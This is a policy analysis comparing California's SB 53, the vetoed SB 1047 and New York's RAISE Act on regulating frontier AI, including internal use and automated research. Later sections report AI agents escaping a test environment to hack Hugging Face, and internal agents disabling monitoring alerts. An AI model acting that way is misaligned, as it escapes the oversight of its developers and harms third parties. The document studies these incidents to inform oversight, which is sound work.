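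A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As training runs get larger, it covers more models that are no longer at the frontier. Developers also need less compute over time to reach the same capability. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need an eighth as much in four years, well under the US threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

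### Revenue thresholds

In California, a company that trains a model over the computation threshold has a few duties even if its revenue is below $500 million. Above that amount, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Its affiliates' revenue counts too, so a rich company can't escape the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first earned over $500 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

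California's legislators did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they accept that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. But a company without revenue may already be at the frontier. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 run costs around $100 million. At that rate, B's model would cost about $400 million, and a company that can spend that much can also afford to write a safety framework.

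The revenue test may make more sense later, because if hundreds of models pass 10^26 operations, some will belong to small companies well behind the leaders. Raising the computation threshold would also spare those companies, without exempting B.

Before it was amended, New York's law would have covered B. Its main targets were developers that spend more than $100 million on computation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment replaced this spending threshold with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

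The closest real company to B in 2025 was Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It had raised billions of dollars and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had not published any training figures, so it was unclear whether it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### Cost, capability, designation and company-wide rules

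Lawmakers could base the threshold on spending instead of revenue. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no computation threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. It would cover B. But costs are hard to compare because some developers rent chips and others own them. California's vetoed SB 1047, which combined a computation threshold with a cost threshold, addressed this by pricing every training run at average cloud rates.

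Capability tests measure danger more directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers them promising, but asks which tests are trustworthy enough to use. A developer can test a model only once it exists, so a capability threshold could apply when A's staff first use the model, but not before A trains it. An early draft of SB 1047 tried to combine computation and capability by covering any model trained with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to match the benchmark performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This threshold would have kept pace with better algorithms, but developers would have had to predict their models' benchmark results.

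Thresholds based on the number of users would miss A for nine months and B forever.

Another option is to let officials choose which models are covered. The European Commission can designate models that fall below the EU's threshold. In the United States, a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without naming a computation figure, and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify, according to Crowell & Moring. Officials can use designation to cover a small model that is surprisingly capable. But they can only designate models they know about, and developers have more difficulty telling in advance whether they are covered.

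A more fundamental alternative is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with a trigger such as the company's spending on AI research and development. Such a rule would cover A and B even in months when they release nothing. Companies would also gain less from splitting work among several models, or from moving computing power from a restricted model to others, as OpenAI did with Astra.

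The California Report warns against general company-level thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry might be covered merely for trying out AI. A threshold based on AI research spending largely avoids this problem because it is specific to the industry, although companies would argue about which expenses to include. It would still miss a small group that obtained a strong model's weights and fine-tuned them cheaply.

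### Why lawmakers still use computation

A major advantage of using training computation in a law meant to apply before release is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The California Report adds that it can be measured in fairly authoritative ways and that the companies running data centres may be able to check it. Training computation also tracks capability to some extent, which is why Epoch AI can infer it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computation they spend on each answer.

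The relationship is loose, however. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about two-thirds more training computation than GPT-4o, yet many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The California Report also objects that computation varies greatly between, say, text and video models, and that it doesn't measure how widely people use a model. It concludes that training computation should not be the only test and works best as an initial filter that is easy to apply, with closer scrutiny for the models it selects. Such a filter would be enough to start a law's duties for A and B before training, provided that no revenue test then exempted B.

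The weak point is that companies report the figures themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on self-reported computation. None had an independent technical way to confirm a figure or discover an undisclosed training run. The California Report cites an earlier New York AI law as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, many may conclude that it doesn't. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to take outside verification into account when it recommends new definitions.

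Large runs are difficult to hide completely. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 100,000 of them would need almost four months to train A's large model. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. But those records don't cover a developer's own data centre, and a customer can split a run between several providers. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster of chips, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Chips that securely count their own operations would be a better check, and many treaty proposals depend on them. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use.

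## California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on developers to supply their computation figures, write the required safety plans, decide how much risk is too much, and choose what to assess when their own staff use a model. Governor Newsom signed the Act in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow the same pattern, so the Act's wording matters beyond California.

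### Which risks count

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

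The definition covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, including risks from Company A's internal research and from the theft of weights from its servers. It fits less well with automated research, which the Act never mentions. The usual fear about automated research is of a gradual process in which each model speeds up work on the next until people lose track of it. That process would count as a catastrophic risk under the Act only if a developer foresaw a single disastrous incident at the end of it.

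### The safety framework

A large frontier developer, such as Company A, must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce the risks it finds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the response to incidents. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or a level of risk at which a developer must stop. It seems Company A could satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it hires them only when its own staff think them useful.

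The leading companies had already published such documents voluntarily, as the Legislature acknowledges in its findings. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework.

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computation, so A needs a framework while the run is still under way. But the Act attaches no condition to the run, so A doesn't have to pass a test, obtain approval or wait for anyone to read the framework.

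A developer can easily change its framework. It must review the framework once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose developer A's framework forbids the model from launching training runs by itself, and on March 1 the research team decides this restriction is slowing it down. A can amend the framework the next day and has until April 1 to publish the change. The Act sets no standard for the justification, so A could write that its competitors have no such restriction. It is also unclear which version binds A until it publishes the new one.

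### Internal use before release

The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These provisions require the developer to describe its approach and follow it, but not to assess every model before staff use it. The Act doesn't define "extensively", so the developer also decides when internal use requires a review.

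A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". Three months is a long time in AI development, because the sharp rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research took only six months.

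The office must restrict access to the summaries, and California's public records law does not apply to them. This secrecy is sensible because the summaries may describe weaknesses in a company's security. The Act does not let the office demand the full assessment, inspect the model or order a change. An official who found a summary alarming would have to persuade the company or the Attorney General to act.

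### Reports at release

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

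Under the Act, giving a model to an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as release. Without this exception, a developer would have to publish a report before sending a model to safety testers. But the exception also covers contractors who help build the model, so quite a few outsiders could be using it before any report is due.

Company A would never have to publish a report, because its large model stays internal and the small model it sells probably falls well below the compute threshold. A's framework has to apply to its frontier models but doesn't have to name them. A could therefore finish nine months of automated research and sell the result without telling the public that the large model existed.

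### Incident reports

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
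- theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

All of these except deception require serious harm to have happened already. If a foreign government stole A's weights, SB 53 would not require A to report the theft until it had led to an injury or to damage on a catastrophic scale. By then the thieves might have been running the model for months. The deception category could give earlier warning, but the developer is the first to judge whether the model's conduct increased catastrophic risk.

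### Whistleblowers

SB 53 depends heavily on what companies report about themselves, so their employees are an important check. The Act forbids every frontier developer, including B, from silencing or punishing certain employees who take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

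The burden of proof is fairly favourable to an employee who sues over retaliation. The employee has to show only that speaking up was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a research engineer at A who noticed agents launching unapproved training runs might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, so the gap matters most when conduct is dangerous but legal, as much of A's would be.

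### Exemptions and the September 2025 amendments

SB 53 has no exemption for research, so A could not escape it by calling its internal work scientific, as it might try under the EU Act. Its exemptions instead narrow what counts as a catastrophic risk. They exclude information already public in a similar form, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

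SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception could matter if a company did its most sensitive work for a federal agency under secrecy terms that ruled out reports to California. Developers may follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the Office of Emergency Services has designated it as equivalent or stricter. Cities and counties cannot adopt their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

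An earlier draft of SB 53 was stricter and required outside audits. According to the California Legislature's analysis, Assembly amendments of September 5, 2025 added the Transparency in Frontier AI Act to the bill. The enacted text requires a developer only to describe its approach to using third parties. It still requires developers to follow their frameworks, but it omits the most direct way for the state to check that they do, which was an independent auditor's assessment.

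### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The same penalty applies if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

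Company A earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. If it skipped all three quarterly summaries during its nine months of internal research, it would owe at most $3 million, assuming each skipped summary counts as one violation.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to them. The Attorney General might still use other laws against them, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

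### What Companies A and B would have to do

| Duty | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, from the start of training | No |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk to the state | Yes, every three months or on a schedule it chooses | No |
| Publish a transparency report | No, because it never releases the large model | No, because it never releases anything |
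| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel | Yes |
| Maximum penalty under the Act | $1 million per violation | None |

A would have more paperwork, but it could do the same training run and the same nine months of research. SB 53 would slow A down only if A's own framework contained a demanding promise, such as to pause when the model reached a certain capability, and A kept that promise instead of amending it.

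Outsiders would see almost nothing of B's work. The state would most likely learn about B's model from an employee, unless a company with enough revenue controls B.

### Whether disclosure is enough

SB 53 gives a court no standard for calling a company's protocols for catastrophic risk too weak. A company could write down a brief annual review, one mild safeguard and a very high threshold for concern, then comply with all three. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) slightly overstates the problem when it complains that the Act would accept a promise to do "essentially nothing". The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a page announcing that a company has no protocols might not count as one.

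ARI also objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects the Attorney General to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion, and therefore to act only in fairly egregious cases. The Act also provides no emergency power for dangers already unfolding. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The fullest defence of the Act is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but that waiting leaves society exposed. Companies hold most of the expertise, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check their claims. The evidence can inform later laws, including a federal one. John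 Bailey, in an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, also calls transparency the right start.

Some of the Carnegie contributors have a stake in the matter, though their argument may still be right. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the California Report, which first proposed "trust but verify", and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has since joined OpenAI.

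The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency and objects mainly to copying it into federal law, which is harder to change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not want it to be the final law on the subject either. The two sides disagree mainly about verification, and the text of SB 53 supports ARI's position because it gives the state no right to inspect the material behind the summaries it receives.

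The other difficulty with the Carnegie argument is delay. If a developer reported an incident in February 2026, the public would learn of it from an anonymised report that the state must start producing in January 2027. If legislators passed a new law that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028, almost two years after the incident. That pace may be fine for a risk that grows slowly, but a company that automated its research in nine months would have finished long before the law took effect.

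### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The duty to follow a framework faced an early test in February 2026, when the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception, sabotage of safety research and concealment of abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release (Fortune, 2026).

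OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI had written the rule, and it published its interpretation alongside the release in question. It may well have meant the rule that way all along, but an outsider would struggle to prove it if it hadn't, and The Midas Project could not itself sue for the penalty. The case also shows that SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break.

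### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the testing of unreleased models, but it based the case on laws much older than SB 53. OpenAI had announced in July that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company before suing, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

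According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with and training models. He also alleges that the company missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He says OpenAI has since admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), calls the tests "unsafe experiments".

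The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger the public. The caption does not cite SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, so the case may still involve SB 53.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the suit. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers the omission a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap, because breaking into a company's servers will rarely injure anyone or cause $1 billion in damage. The definition's deception category might apply, but an agent that exploits a flaw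 in its test environment has not necessarily deceived its developer.

Other allegations look closer to breaches of SB 53. Bonta says that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. But breaking an internal policy violates SB 53 only if the policy is part of the framework, and the penalty would still be small. In the suit, Bonta asks for remedies that SB 53 doesn't offer. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and, as Boone reports, to give up any profits from them. If he wins, the order could change how the company tests models before release.

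At a press conference, Bonta said, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That would be a sufficiency standard that applies before release. SB 53 contains no such rule, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show whether the state's general law already does.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents act against instructions. The company said it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General.

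### What the state could find out

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about.

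If that is right, it weakens the case for SB 53 as a source of evidence. The Act had been in force for more than ten months, and if its summaries and incident reports had given the state a full picture, Attorney General Bonta would have had less need to demand one. The Office of Emergency Services may have known more than he did, since the Act limits who can read the summaries. But Bonta is the official who can sue, and evidence that stays in that office is of little use to him.

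The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. That behaviour comes close to fitting the deception category of critical safety incident. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state under SB 53, because the public records law does not cover incident reports.

Officials need expertise to judge even complete reports. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written prompts to restrain them. A company could list both measures in its framework, and an official without expertise couldn't tell whether they worked. SB 53 created no specialist regulator and instead gave more tasks to the Office of Emergency Services, the Attorney General's office and the Department of Technology. The Office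 of Emergency Services has gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. The OpenAI complaint lists eight of the Attorney General's lawyers alongside Bonta, which suggests that a single case against a frontier developer can take a lot of work.

### Calls to strengthen the Act

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had good reason to appear cooperative after such a public accident, and stricter rules would bind its rivals too. Still, the request makes it harder to argue that developers could not operate under a stronger law.

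Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California's three priorities should be to strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

For Company A, better incident reporting would have to include escapes and thefts of weights that have not yet hurt anyone. A response to recursive self-improvement would need to replace the undefined word "extensively" with a trigger tied to automated research itself, such as a model starting to launch training runs. This would make Company A report earlier, but it could go on as before unless the state could also order it to stop. If California applied the new duties only to large frontier developers, Company B would still have none of them.

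## California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Legislators in California and New York have passed bills that would have covered Company B and banned some conduct outright. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in June 2025 with a similar ban, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with milder wording from California law.

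### What SB 1047 required before training

SB 1047 covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some heavily fine-tuned versions, according to the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It had no revenue test, and A's and B's models would each cost about $400 million to train, so both companies would have had the same duties. From 2027, a state agency could have updated the computation threshold by regulation, whereas only the Legislature can change the one in SB 53.

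SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft by sophisticated attackers and to write a safety protocol objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. OpenAI's framework, which the company called "ambiguous" in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, might have failed that requirement. The protocol would also have had to explain how the developer's tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a dangerous way. That requirement comes much closer to covering automated AI research than anything in SB 53. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full one.

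The developer also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The protocol had to say when the developer would do this, and the developer had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a company could publish its weights without violating it.

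Under SB 1047, developers would not have needed the state's permission to start training, but they would have had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a sufficiency standard, so a developer that wrote a weak protocol and followed it perfectly could still have broken the law.

### A ban that reached internal use

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Before using a model for most purposes, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat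 them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use the model for those purposes or release it.

A ban on release alone would not have restricted A's nine months of internal research, or B at all. According to the amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), an earlier version of the bill had roughly this weakness because it barred only commercial and public use. The final version barred any dangerous use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model", except use to comply with the law. Designing a successor falls outside these exceptions, so the ban could have applied to automated research at both companies.

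The exception for training left a gap. Recursive self-improvement could consist of A repeatedly retraining a single model on code and data that the model had produced, and A could say that it was only training the covered model.

### Audits, data centres and penalties

From 2026, SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted material and publish a redacted report. They would also have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement within 30 days of first using a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The statement would have described the harm the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent it. A and B would therefore have had to tell the state about their internal models within the first month of such use. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident,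 including a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

The bill also placed duties on operators of data centre clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough in theory to finish a 10^26 run in under 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to check the customer's identity, source of payment and purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to keep records for seven years, show them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to shut the customer's work down. These duties would have given the state a second way to learn of B's training run if B rented its chips, but not if B owned them, because there would have been no customer to check.

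The Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For A or B, the maximum fine would be $40 million and then $120 million. Both are less than the $200 million we assumed A would lose from a one-month delay. But the Attorney General could also ask for damages and, more importantly, for a court order to stop the activity.

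### Newsom's veto and the replies

The bill drew loud opposition from Silicon Valley before the final vote (Fortune, 2024). Newsom vetoed it, arguing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Governor of California, 2024) that it could create "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data (The Decoder). He accepted that California might have to act alone, but wanted any such law to rest on "empirical evidence and science" (Legal Dive).

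Newsom had a point about small models. A's distilled model would probably have escaped SB 1047, since it was neither a copy of the large model nor expensive enough to count by itself. But that is a reason to add some small models to the law, not to leave out the large ones. His point about high-risk settings favors laws like Colorado's, which would not have affected A's research. thezvi similarly replied that if companies develop a system unsafely, restrictions on its use come too late, because nobody can enforce them on the users, let alone on the system. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that with the bill vetoed, companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

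Newsom's later decisions make the veto harder to defend on the grounds he gave. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. By September 2026 he was also proposing "kill switches" for AI, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). SB 1047 had required something very similar. But Newsom had asked for evidence, and by then AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies.

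### What New York removed and kept

New York's June 2025 bill resembled SB 1047, but its duties applied later in a model's development. The version published by the New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), imposed duties on developers before they "deployed" a frontier model but none before they trained it. It also forbade deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

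The bill's definition of deployment covered the developer's own use of a model as well as its release. It made exceptions for training, developing or evaluating that model, for evaluating other frontier models, and for complying with the law. It made no exception for using a model to build another, so A's automated research would probably have counted as deployment.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, as Davis Polk explains. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one.

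| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No deployment if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | Must be "appropriate" to prevent unreasonable risk | The developer must describe its own and follow the description |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Release and most internal use | Release only |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
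| Distilled models | Covered if training cost over $5 million | No special rule |
| Harm in question | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such requirement |
| Safety plan | State officials can read it almost unredacted on request | The developer publishes it and may redact it |
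| Risk from internal use | No regular reports | Summaries every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but for fewer kinds of incident |
| Registration | None | Required for large frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

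Some of the new provisions are stricter. They lower the harm threshold, expand the definition to include a model that evades its developer's control, and require regular summaries of internal risk. But they mostly determine what a developer must write down.

The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline, which is one-fifth as long as California's, but applies it to a narrower set of events. The June bill covered theft of weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face might well have qualified. The amended law uses California's definition, under which most incidents count only after someone has been hurt.

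It is less clear whether the amended law still allows injunctions. The June bill expressly let the Attorney General seek one. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, lists injunctions among the amended law's remedies, but the penalty clause in the text published by the New York State Senate mentions only fines. The Attorney General may still be able to get a court order under the state's general law against repeated illegal conduct in business. However, the company would have to have broken some rule, and the amended law no longer includes the rule against dangerous deployment.

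Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because it gave companies operating in both states clearer expectations. Companies benefit from one set of rules, but California could have provided the same benefit by adopting New York's June bill.

### The register and the office that runs it

Under the amended law, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This is the only clause left that forbids development. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, which A earns in under two seconds. The statement must list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but doesn't have to include anything about models, chips or training runs. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

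The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT is also responsible for the state's other AI and digital technology laws, according to Ogletree Deakins' *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*. It receives the incident reports and internal-risk summaries, and can pass them to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. From 2028, DIGIT must also publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the Act.

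DIGIT's most useful power may be to write rules. It has to agree before a developer can adopt a slower schedule for its summaries, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services only receives notice. DIGIT could probably also define "extensively", and it can consider requiring more information after an incident. But the Act gives it no express power to inspect a model, demand a full risk assessment or order a company to stop.

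The Act sets no budget for this work, but it charges the costs to large frontier developers in proportional shares, so DIGIT's funding can grow with its workload. Hochul has separately launched an AI research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in backing, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its researchers will study whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them (CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026)), but the RAISE Act gives them no right to examine an unreleased model.

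DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director in September 2026. The registration portal opened on November 10, about seven weeks before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and said it was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That report named no company that had registered. DIGIT must publish a list of companies that register, so outsiders can see which developers consider themselves covered.

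### Whether courts could apply "unreasonable risk"

Opponents of SB 1047 complained that it was vague. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, wrote to legislators that it would "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The bill's text gives this complaint some support, since annual audits were due to begin in January 2026 but the state had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for them. New York's June bill was vague too, since it did not name any test that a developer had to run.

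Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk". American courts already use similar language in negligence cases, where they often follow a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a month's delay would cost A $200 million. If the feared accident would cost $1 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 20 percentage points. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.02 points is enough. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, so each side's experts could give very different figures, and a company would struggle to predict the verdict.

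Unlike New York's June bill, SB 1047 listed factors that courts could consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of similar companies. Comparing protocols would be useful when one developer was less careful than its peers, but much less useful if the whole industry was careless.

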